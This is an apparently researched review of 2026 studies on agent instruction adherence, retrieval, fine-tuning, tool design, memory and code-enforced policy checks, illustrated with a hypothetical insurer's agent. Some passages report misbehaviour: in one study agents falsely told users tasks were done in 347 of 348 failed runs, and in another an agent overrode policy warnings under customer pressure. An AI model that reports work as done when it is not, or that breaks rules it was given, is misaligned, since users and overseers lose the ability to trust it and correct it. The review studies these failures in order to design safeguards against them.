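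An agent can read a clear rule and still not follow it. Coding agents are well suited to measuring this because many software projects keep an instruction file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that agents load at the start of each session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) used such a file to give Claude Code one easy rule, which was to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Without the rule, no model added the comment to any of 1,669 functions, so any use of it was a response to the rule.

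Over 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files and whether another file contradicted the rule. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of these made a detectable difference, and the agent followed the rule in 60% to 68% of functions. If the insurer's agent quoted the policy clause at that rate, around 700 of its 2,000 daily decisions would omit it.

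The kind of task mattered far more than the file. The agent followed the rule in 84% of functions when it built a simple button and 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. It also tended to follow the rule less often as a session went on. In one type of file within a dashboard task, it marked 98% of the first three functions but 14% of the sixteenth and later ones. McMillan noticed this decline only after collecting the data, and the rate held steady in other file types, so the decline needs a separate test. Claude Opus 4.7 followed the rule 82% of the time, but it ran in a newer version of Claude Code that let it reason for longer.

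Average compliance is similar in real projects. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 code changes that agents made under them. The researchers wrote programs to check whether agents followed individual instructions, and could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change. Agents complied 59.8% of the time on average, but followed most instructions either always or never.

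That would help developers, who could find the ignored rules by testing and then reword them or enforce them in code. However, about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change, so they could only score 0% or 100%, which exaggerates the split. McMillan's single rule, with hundreds of observations in each condition, was sometimes followed and sometimes ignored.

### More rules, longer contexts and new wording

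The chance that a model follows every rule in a prompt falls quickly as the number of rules grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on writing a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as a word limit, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked each rule. The table shows how often a model followed all of them, with 160 attempts per cell.

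| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Some of this decline is expected, because each added rule is another chance to fail. But if Claude Sonnet 5 had followed each rule independently, at the rate its ten-rule result implies, it would have followed all 40 rules 77% of the time (0.938^4), and it did so only 24% of the time. Adding rules therefore lowered its chance of following each one, probably because it had more to keep track of and because some rules made others harder to follow. For example, it's hard to fit dozens of required words into an essay with a word limit.

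An agent's prompt is rarely this demanding, because few of the insurer's 80 rules would apply to any one letter. But agents also struggle with realistic prompts. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including AgentIF, a 2025 test that took its instructions from real agent applications. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of those instructions. In coding, *SWE-IF* (2025) found that most leading models followed all their instructions less than half the time when given three or more.

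Developers can easily miss these failures if they have another model check the output. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten instructions and found that as the number grew, models still followed most of the instructions but were less likely to follow all of them. Kutomanov reports that with ten instructions, a judge model rated 65.7% of answers as fully compliant, while a program found that only 21.3% were.

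Models also follow instructions less reliably in longer conversations. In a 50-turn test that Kutomanov describes, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last, and by more than 38% when several constraints applied. Repeating the instructions near the end of the context raised compliance by 22.3 points in one 2024 test, and often restored it to between 90% and 100% in a 2026 test. A scaffold can automatically repeat the rules for the letter just before the agent writes it.

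Models also miss facts in long documents. Eliav hid the answers to questions in an invented encyclopaedia of up to 512,000 tokens. All five models answered almost perfectly up to 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and 82% to 87% in three other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 found between 67% and 87%, and did best with plain text. No model invented a missing fact, but they often declined to answer. An insurer whose agent reads long patient files should test it on files of that length, in the format the agent will see.

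Eliav found no layout that reliably made models follow more rules. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth, so prompt-writing advice that works for one model may not work for another.

Rewording a task can also turn success into failure. Kutomanov describes a test that presented each task in several close variants and gave credit only if the model solved them all. Scores fell by up to 61.8%, and by 18.3% for GPT-5, the most robust model. These drops overstate the effect of wording, because a model that sometimes fails would also lose points if it had to pass the identical task several times. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing success rates, and they still found a drop for several models.

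### Do instruction files help coding agents?

Following a project's instructions doesn't necessarily help an agent finish its task. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-generated files also raised the cost by 20% to 23%.

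The agents did act on the files. They used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which explains some of the extra cost. But descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only what an agent needs and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as an unusual convention.

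*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result from 288 runs with newer agents. Claude Code passed 53.3% of attempts without a context file, 55.6% with the whole file in its prompt, and 55.6% with topic pages it could open when needed. For Codex, the figures were 58.8%, 56.9% and 52.9%. With only 17 tasks, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect about four times in ten.

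In the near misses he examined, the agents had usually understood the project but had made a subtle error or chosen the wrong design, and nothing in the instruction file would have prevented it. A warning that one project's full test suite took over 20 minutes did seem to help. With the warning in its prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite less often and finished about 24% sooner, though this was tested on only five tasks.

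Both studies measured whether the code passed hidden tests, not whether it followed the project's conventions, so an up-to-date instruction file may still help a team keep its code consistent. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) explains why an old file can do damage. A line telling agents to report progress with Python's print() function is worded as a command, but it records how the code looked when someone wrote it. When the code changes, the line is out of date but still reads as an order. Claude Code adds text telling the model that it "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written", whereas the model sees the current code only when it opens a file. The insurer has the same problem if a skill on knee surgery repeats last year's policy. It's safer for the skill to contain the procedure and a pointer to the current policy.

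### What experts can and cannot write down

In the ten *SkillsBench* tasks that gained most from skills, the useful content was concrete, such as scripts with tested settings, the right data source and its quirks, the exact file format, and conditions that a correct answer must satisfy. An expert can write down all of these, and a program can check many of them.

Many of the instructions people write are less precise. Voria and colleagues extracted 14,902 instructions from people's instruction files and classed only 44% as explicit, concrete enough to act on, and checkable in the resulting code. In the sample that a person checked, the share was 28%. Some of the rest were good instructions that leave no trace in the code, such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for common coding mistakes). Others were too vague for anyone to tell whether an agent had followed them.

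Some expertise is very hard to put into words. Jiang and colleagues use psychology's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. Experts differ from beginners less in the facts they know than in how many situations they respond to automatically. Interviewing the insurer's best reviewer would therefore produce the official criteria but probably miss many of the cues she responds to.

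Examples can capture some of this. The insurer could put several difficult physiotherapy cases into a skill, with the reviewers' decisions, and let the model infer the pattern. Reviewers could also turn part of their judgement into a rule, such as "treatment has not failed if the patient attended fewer than eight of 12 sessions". The rule would handle most cases but wrongly reject a patient who stopped after five sessions because the exercises damaged the knee. Reviewers could easily write an exception for that patient, but each exception adds another rule for the agent to follow.

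## Retrieval, tools and memory

A written procedure can tell the insurer's agent to quote the policy clause behind each decision, but the scaffold has to supply the clause, and it does this by retrieving documents. Tools let the agent look up live records, such as the patient's plan, and take actions, such as filing the decision. The scaffold may also include a memory of how similar cases went. Any of these can give the model wrong or outdated information, and the model often uses it anyway.

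### From a document store to an answer

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, built a typical retrieval system. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for answering with retrieved text.) It works in five steps:

1. A program splits every document into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last 300 tokens of the one before, so a rule that straddles a boundary will probably appear whole in one of them.
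2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The program multiplies the question's vector by each chunk's, number by number, and adds up the products. It keeps the 20 chunks with the highest totals.
4. A slower model reads the question alongside each of the 20 chunks and ranks them again. The best four stay.
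5. The program places those four chunks before the question and instructs the model to answer only from them.

Embedding search can match a doctor's question about "knee replacement" to a policy on "total knee arthroplasty". Keyword search scores chunks by the words they share with the question, so it works better for exact strings such as billing codes. Some systems combine the two. An agent can also use search as a tool, choosing its own search terms and trying again if the first results don't help.

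### Where retrieval goes wrong

A wrong answer may come from the search or from the model's reading of what the search found. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Tax*, separated the two by asking models about long records of past conversations and varying what the models could see. In one condition, they supplied exactly the passages that contained the evidence. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

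| What the model could see | LongMemEval-s (recalling past conversations) | PersonaMem-v2 (applying a user's preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the record | 17.6% | 28.5% |
| The whole record | 84.0% | 43.6% |
| Passages from one round of search | 82.0% | 45.1% |
| Passages from two rounds of search | 90.0% | 48.4% |
| Exactly the right passages | 92.8% | 69.7% |

On LongMemEval-s, 18 in 100 answers were wrong after one round of search. A second round prevented eight of these errors, and having the right passages would have prevented about 11. The model got the other seven wrong even with the right text. On PersonaMem-v2, it got 30% of the questions wrong with the right text, so better search alone could not have fixed those errors. The insurer can run the same test by pasting the correct clause into a failed case. If the agent still gets the case wrong, a better search engine won't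 help.

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) warns that if the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it. Suppose the request is for a total knee replacement, but the insurer's agent finds the policy on partial knee replacement. The letter will quote a real clause accurately, and a program that checks the quotation against the policy store will approve it.

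The model may also ignore a useful passage. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which agents rarely acted on useful information they came across while working. Putting such information in the task prompt raised success from about 56% to 76%. In the paper's own tests, agents used documentation attached to the request much more than documentation in the system prompt or a tool's description. It's therefore safer to put the policy clause next to the case it applies to.

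Finally, the source may be out of date. Search ranks passages by how well they match the question, and last year's knee policy matches about as well as this year's. The insurer has to delete withdrawn policies or filter them out by date.

A company can also train the parts of a retrieval system. Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned the embedding model and the answering model separately, together and in two phases. All the strategies improved answers by about the same amount, but some needed considerably more computation than others.

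### Training facts into the weights

A model that had learned every policy would have nothing to look up. In 2023, the evidence was against this approach. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about American events that took place after the tested models' training data ended. They then either let the models search Wikipedia articles about those events or trained the models further on the articles' text. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 on events from 2024 and added supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. Both teams tested Mistral 7B, an open-weight model:

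| Mistral 7B | Ovadia and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48.1% | 27.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 65.4% |
| Training on the text | 50.4% | 32.0% |
| Training on the text and ten paraphrases of it | 58.8% | not tested |
| Training on questions and answers | not tested | 81.3% |

Training on plain text barely helped in either study. Supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval in the 2026 test, but the training and test questions, written by different models, came from the same short passages. All the questions were multiple choice, so the trained model only had to recognise the right option, whereas the insurer's agent would have to produce the rule itself.

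Training on new facts can also damage old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model on mixtures of facts it already knew and facts it didn't, then tested it on other facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. They fitted this formula:

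accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of familiar facts that the model gets right, and U is the share made up of unfamiliar facts that it has learned. A model that had fully learned an entirely familiar set would score about 44%, compared with 29% for an entirely unfamiliar one. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, but only because the model had learned few of the new facts by then, so it would not help an insurer that wants the model to learn its policies.

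Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that training on a mixture with 8,000 new facts lowered a small model's accuracy by about 15 points on facts it already knew. The main cause was probably similarity between names. After learning that the invented city of Bergadena was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random codes replaced the invented names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. Penalising the model when its outputs drifted from those of an earlier copy cut the loss to about two points, and it still learned nearly as many new facts. An insurer's plans and policies often have similar names, so training on them may do more damage.

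With enough rewritten text, training can now match retrieval. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that varied rephrasings helped models learn new facts and keep old ones. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a model write up to 700 million tokens of questions, answers and rewritten documents for a collection of stories, about 400 times the length of the originals. Small models trained this way beat retrieval in five of six comparisons across fiction, medicine and finance, with an average relative gain of 2.6%.

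To match retrieval on the stories, a model with 14 billion parameters (weights) would have to train on generated text an estimated 102 times as long as the original, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on text 813 times as long. If the insurer's policies ran to a million tokens, it would have to generate about 100 million tokens to train the larger model, and probably repeat some of that work whenever the policies changed. Combining training with retrieval gave the best results, 9.1% better than retrieval alone. In the 2023 study, by contrast, Mistral 7B did slightly worse with both (83.0%) than with retrieval alone.

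The quality of the training examples also matters. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) tested LoRA adapters on questions about 15 documents, without letting the model see the documents. Accuracy rose from 57.7% with examples the model had generated itself to 85.7% after the researchers curated them, for instance by dropping trivia and duplicates. One answer in seven would still be wrong, and a reviewer would have no passage to check it against.

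### The construction-standards study

A small fine-tuned model can beat a larger one that uses retrieval. *Suppressing Domain-Specific Hallucination in Construction LLMs* (Yasuno, 2026) compared three systems on 100 questions about Japan's technical standards for rivers, dams and sediment control. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 3.

| System | Average mark | Gain | Answers marked 3 | Answers marked 0 or 1 | Seconds per answer |
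|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-billion-parameter model alone | 2.29 | – | 60% | 28% | 42.2 |
| Same model with graph retrieval | 2.62 | +0.33 | 77% | 13% | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | 2.92 | +0.63 | 92% | 0% | 14.2 |

The retrieval system searched a knowledge graph, a network of 200 entries for things like chapters, facilities and hazards, with 268 links between them. One link connects a certain type of dam to the stability calculation it requires. To train the smaller model, Yasuno had the larger one write 715 questions and answers from the same links. Training took 28.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

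The fine-tuned model gave no very poor answers, which matters for reliability, and it answered three times as fast. But it's unclear from the study how much of these gains came from fine-tuning, because both are measured against the 20-billion-parameter model and Yasuno never tested the smaller model without fine-tuning. Three of the larger model's answers scored zero because it kept repeating a phrase, which has little to do with its knowledge of dams.

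The retrieval system was also weak. Its graph covered only a small part of a standard that runs to several volumes, and it could pass on at most 2,000 characters per question. For a question about emergency dam inspections, it returned entries on another subject, and the larger model's score fell from 1 to 0. A search of the full text might have done better. The test also used 100 questions and one model as judge, so small differences in score mean little.

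The fine-tuned model did worse than the larger model without fine-tuning on three short questions that each had one exact answer, such as a sedimentation formula. The insurer has many such facts, including deadlines, session counts and coverage limits.

### Describing tools and filling in calls

Retrieval supplies existing text, but the agent needs tools to look up a patient's current plan or file a decision. The scaffold gives the model each tool's name, description and list of arguments with their types. The insurer's "get_plan" tool, for example, might take a member number and a date. The model compares the request with the descriptions, picks a tool and writes the arguments.

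In *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced a fine-tuned agent for manufacturing staff at Samsung with one that relied on detailed tool documentation instead of fine-tuning. Their template covers each tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, the phrases people use for each input, what to do when an input is missing, and which tools usually come before or after it. For a tool that reports a machine's status, for example, it would list "Is machine 7 up?" as a typical request.

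The system without fine-tuning chose the right tool for 97.0% of test requests and filled in the arguments correctly for 82.6%, compared with 87.9% and 77.5% for the fine-tuned system. It also took 30 person-months to build, while the fine-tuned system took 40. However, the two systems had different tools and test questions, and the team could use models of up to 120 billion parameters for the first system but only 30 billion for the fine-tuned one. The results therefore show that documentation can work well, but not that it works better than fine-tuning.

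Both systems had more trouble with arguments than with choosing a tool. Many tools used the same argument names, and a name can mean different things in different tools. If "date" means the date of the request in one of the insurer's tools and the date of the operation in another, the agent may look up the wrong year's plan. Cho and colleagues recommend making the names consistent or stating the difference in the documentation.

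Having more tools probably also makes it harder for an agent to choose the right one. Agents choose tools from short descriptions, as they do skills, and they chose the wrong skill more often as the number of skills grew.

Agents recover from a bad call more often when the tool reports an error. An explicit error such as "unknown field: operation_date" gives the agent something to correct, and a program can collect such errors and turn them into new rules. If the tool ignores the unknown field and reports success, the agent has no sign of a problem. In tests of real services that Xu and colleagues cite, 44 of 61 constraints that appeared only in written documentation failed silently when a call broke them, compared with none of the 111 constraints that a program could check. In another study they cite, agents recovered 37% less often from silent failures than from explicit errors. The insurer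 should therefore put as many constraints as it can into the argument list, where a program can reject a bad call.

### What agents store after a task

Without memory, an agent starts every task from scratch. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that crashes the software with a fix on Friday and tries the same fix again on Monday. Some memory systems store facts about a user, such as preferences, while others store experience of how to do a task. According to *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026), stored experience can be comments on a failed attempt, lessons from several attempts, or a reusable sequence of steps. Recall usually works like document search. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes an influential early design that ranked memories by relevance, importance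 and recency.

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a system that IBM uses in its products. After each task, a model reads the trajectory and writes one to three short lessons, based on the task's result rather than the agent's opinion of whether it succeeded. The system then groups similar lessons, merges those that give the same advice, and records how many lessons went into each resulting guideline. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines. For a new task, the agent receives either all the guidelines or a selection that combines those drawn from the most lessons with those from similar tasks.

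The team tested this on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine applications such as email and shopping. With all its guidelines, DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 79.8% to 89.3%. The share of scenarios in which it passed every version of the task, a closer measure of reliability, rose from 64.3% to 80.4%. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, and to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. GLM-5 didn't improve.

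When a model condensed DeepSeek's lessons into 12 general rules, the gain was 2.9 points instead of 9.5. Most of the 191 guidelines were each based on a single lesson, and a summary tends to drop such guidelines.

A guideline drawn from many lessons can also be wrong. One such guideline told agents to keep requesting pages of results until a page had fewer items than the limit. An agent assumed the limit was 20 when it was five, so it stopped after the first page. The team had to reword the guideline by hand.

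Individual results were also noisy, with about 32 of the 168 tasks switching between pass and fail across identical DeepSeek runs. The 9.5-point gain is 16 tasks, well above the five or so that the team treats as noise in the total number of passes.

### A memory that did not help

*Beyond pass@1* tested a different kind of memory, a notepad that the agent uses within one task. Ten open-weight models each attempted 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, three times with the notepad and three times without it. The tasks ranged from under five minutes of human work to over two hours.

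Without the notepad, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1% on the longer ones. On the researchers' measure of partial completion, scores for coding fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but scores for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes or more need only four to eight tool calls.

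The notepad didn't raise any model's partial-completion score on the two longest groups of tasks. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for Kimi K2.5 and from 0.71 to 0.58 for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model. Two other models lost 0.06 and 0.08, and the remaining six lost 0.03 or less. The paper reports that the notepad hurt six models and left four unaffected, but it labels a loss of 0.03 as neutral for one model and harmful for two others. It is fairer to count only the four models with the largest losses as hurt.

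The researchers think this happens because each note uses up a step and the growing notepad, which the scaffold inserts into the prompt on every turn, takes up context. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since they didn't vary note length or the number of steps. They also capped each run at 120,000 input tokens, so any extra text would use up that limit sooner.

The IBM guidelines came from other tasks, so they could give the agent new information. Notes from the current task mostly repeat what is already in its context. Such notes might still help in runs so long that the scaffold has to summarise or drop the early history.

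Systems that store memories of past conversations often do worse than searching the original text. He et al. compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval, using three models and three benchmarks. Only nine of the 99 results beat two rounds of search, by at most 3.9 points. This comparison slightly disadvantages the memory systems, because the team matched their retrieval budgets to a single round of search, which a few more results beat. Some systems lost information when they rewrote the conversations; Memory-R2 kept only 72.6% of sampled facts fully intact. Others kept the facts but split or reworded them in ways that made them harder to find. The insurer should therefore keep the original records searchable, even if it also stores summaries.

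### When remembered experience goes out of date

Xu and colleagues tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it. Six models worked with a simulated calendar, task list and mail service. An agent completed one task, then got a similar one after a detail of the service had changed, such as the field "attendees" being renamed "guests". The service accepted calls in the old form without an error but ignored the old field.

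| Agent's earlier experience | Success when the documentation didn't explain what a value meant |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| With the current version | 100% |
| With the old version | 23% |

Agents with outdated experience of a tool often failed even with complete documentation. They succeeded 26% to 49% of the time, depending on the type of change, compared with 88% to 100% for agents without experience. Experienced agents often wrote "attendees" when the tool's definition listed "guests", and they searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done. The same failure appeared whether the experience was in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a skill.

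Telling the agents about the update barely helped. Having them read back the stored record after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. For the insurer, a program could make the same check without calling the model, by comparing the decision the agent meant to file with the one in the claims system.

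## Workflow rules enforced in code

A program that compares the filed decision with the intended one catches a mistake after the agent has made it. Code can also prevent mistakes, because every tool call goes through the program around the model, which can block any call that breaks a rule.

### Telling the agent and stopping it

A written rule makes a breach less likely but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the insurer's agent follows one such rule 97% of the time, far more often than the coding agents in McMillan's experiments followed theirs, and that the rule applies four times in each case. If the breaches are independent, 88.5% of cases (0.97^4) will have no breach, and the other 11.5%, about 230 a day, will have at least one. If the breaches cluster in the same cases, fewer cases will have one, but still at least 3%, or 60 a day. Even at 99.9% compliance, independent breaches would affect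 about eight cases a day.

A code check stops every breach it can recognise, whatever the model writes. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote a benchmark's customer-service rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that their program allows a tool call only if it satisfies those rules. Five small Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden changes in 1,390 runs without the checks, and none with them. The guarantee holds only if every important tool call goes through the program and the program has correct facts about the customer and the order. It does not cover mistakes in translating the policy into Lean.

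### Seven devices

| Device | What the code does | In the insurer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of steps | Allows a step only after an earlier one has succeeded | No medical review until the eligibility lookup returns a result |
| Limited permissions | Restricts the agent to certain tools and records | Access to this patient's file and no other |
| Check before an action | Compares the proposed call with the rules and the current records | Refuse an approval if the plan ended before the operation date |
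| Output validation | Tests the form of what the agent has written | The letter must give a listed reason and quote a current clause |
| Retries | Lets the agent try again, a set number of times | Two more attempts at the letter, then a person |
| Step limit | Stops the run after a number of calls or minutes | Stop after 40 calls and alert staff |
| Human approval | Holds an action until a person accepts it | A clinician signs every denial |

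Checking the order of steps requires a record of what has already happened. LEANGUARD's rules can require that an event happened earlier, that it happened immediately before, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. Of the 1,702 calls the program stopped, 411 broke such a rule, mostly because the agent acted before identifying the customer or reading the record.

Permissions are a simple control, but they can block legitimate work as well as attacks. In a second benchmark, which tests whether attackers can misuse an agent, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changing data. In telecoms, where few tasks did, success stayed at about 75%. An insurer's agent would be safer with read-only access, but it could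 not file decisions.

Retries work better when the agent learns why the program refused a call. In LEANGUARD, the 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when it was told only that the call had not run. When the refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint, the model made 144 blocked calls for 104 actions. Across all five models, the hints raised the share of blocked actions that agents later completed properly, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

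Retries can't help when nothing signals a failure. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of an airline agent's failures left the wrong data in the database without any tool reporting an error. Retrying can also do harm if a call times out after taking effect, since the insurer's agent might then file the same decision twice. To prevent this, LEANGUARD records an action before running it and doesn't automatically repeat one whose outcome is unknown.

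The program can pause for human approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans agent-written code for sensitive tools, stops before running them, and continues only after explicit approval, unless the developer has configured automatic approval. Each approval should cover one exact action. In LEANGUARD, an approval becomes invalid if the details change, and the agent can use it only once. If the insurer's clinician approves a denial for missing records, the agent must not use that signature on a denial for lack of medical need.

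Requiring a clinician to approve denials protects patients only if the clinician has time to review each one. If one case in five is a denial, clinicians have 400 to review each day, which takes 33 hours at five minutes each. They also need the patient's records, because the agent's summary may repeat the misreading that led to the denial.

Enforcing an approval rule does not have to make the work worse. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a team of agents that searched American drug labels and was supposed to call a registration tool to get a supervisor's approval first. Over 15 runs in each condition, enforcement cut unauthorised searches from 40 to zero. All the answers were correct with and without enforcement, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

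### The same policy in the prompt and in code

Most comparisons use *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench (Yao and colleagues). Its standard prompt contains the company's whole policy and tells the agent to "always follow the policy". In its airline tasks, many of the tools don't check that policy, so a forbidden cancellation goes through if the agent attempts it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that the agent has to refuse in some tasks and make the right change in others, so blocking everything would also fail.

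Palumbo and colleagues gave three models the policy in the prompt, then ran the same tasks with code checks added. The table shows pass^4, the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task.

| Model | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with checks | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64.0% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
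| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 68.0% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 67.3% | 71.9% | 74.6% |

Most of the airline gain came from GPT-5.2. Gemini scored eight points lower with the checks, but the airline set has 50 tasks, so the drop is only four tasks and may be due to chance. The checks raised the average cost by under 4%.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, also looked for false blocks. They had Qwen3-235B turn the airline policy into 16 rules, then tried several ways of applying them. Every version of the agent had the full policy in its prompt and attempted each of 50 tasks twice.

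| How the rules reached the agent | Success on one attempt | Success on both attempts | Rule-breaking changes made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26% | 26 |
| Program also shows which rules apply to the record | 52% | 40% | 4 |
| Program also warns, but runs the call if the agent repeats it | 49% | 34% | 8 |
| Program refuses the call | 54% | 44% | 0 |

The three versions with rules had similar success rates, given the margins of error, and differed most clearly in the number of breaches. The agent could override the warnings, and sometimes did when a customer pressed it. In one run, the customer said a colleague had promised a refund, and the agent wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture."

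The strict version refused 33 calls. To check for false blocks, the researchers ran the rules on the 49 changes in the benchmark's correct solutions, and the rules blocked none. This test favours the rules, because the researchers had already used such solutions to fix two of them. One call refused in a live run matched a change in a correct solution, but the agent had attempted it too early, before upgrading the ticket to a class that allowed it.

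For the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, the same checks made no clear difference. It passed 73.0% of attempts without them and 75.5% with them, while pass^4 fell from 56% to 52%. The checks can raise success only by preventing rule breaches, and just 3.5% of this model's unchecked runs broke a rule that the code could catch, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B.

The same paper shows how much a check depends on correct facts. In a simulated purchasing project, users asked for steps out of order, cancelled one, and mentioned finished steps again. Agents had to carry out each step exactly once unless told to redo it. Qwen3-235B handled 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% when a program specified its action on each turn, and 98% when the program also blocked wrong actions. With reasoning before each turn, the corresponding figures were 80%, 80%,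 88% and 95%.

The 98% is weak evidence of the agent's ability, since a simple script that attempted every request would score 99% behind the same checks. When the researchers added an average of about two errors per project to the program's record of finished and required steps, success fell to 41%.

Other experiments confirm that checks reduce breaches, but their results on task success are mixed. Reddy and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. In LEANGUARD, success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals came with hints, which could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when refusals came without hints, a drop that is probably too large to be chance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its checks on τ²-bench.

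### False blocks, unusual cases and upkeep

A badly written check can do more harm than the breaches it prevents. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested ToolGuard, in which a model writes Python checks from the airline policy. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 52% for GPT-5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checks blocked 71% to 79% of attempted changes. The number of tasks Sonnet passed on every attempt rose from 23 to 24 of the 24 with forbidden requests, but fell from 13 to five of the 26 that required a change.

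The main reason is that 29 of the 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups, such as whether the customer has agreed to the price, and ToolGuard's checks can't read the conversation. Kang and colleagues built a rival system in which a second model reads the conversation and judges each change. It raised pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 points. But that model can misjudge. When the researchers planted a false note of approval in the airline's data, the system let through changes in 2 of 96 runs, compared with 11 runs without the system.

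Turning a policy into code automatically can produce rules that make the work impossible. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model extract rules from the airline and retail policies, and 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules had structural defects. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers. In a separate telecoms test, an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment became a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue.

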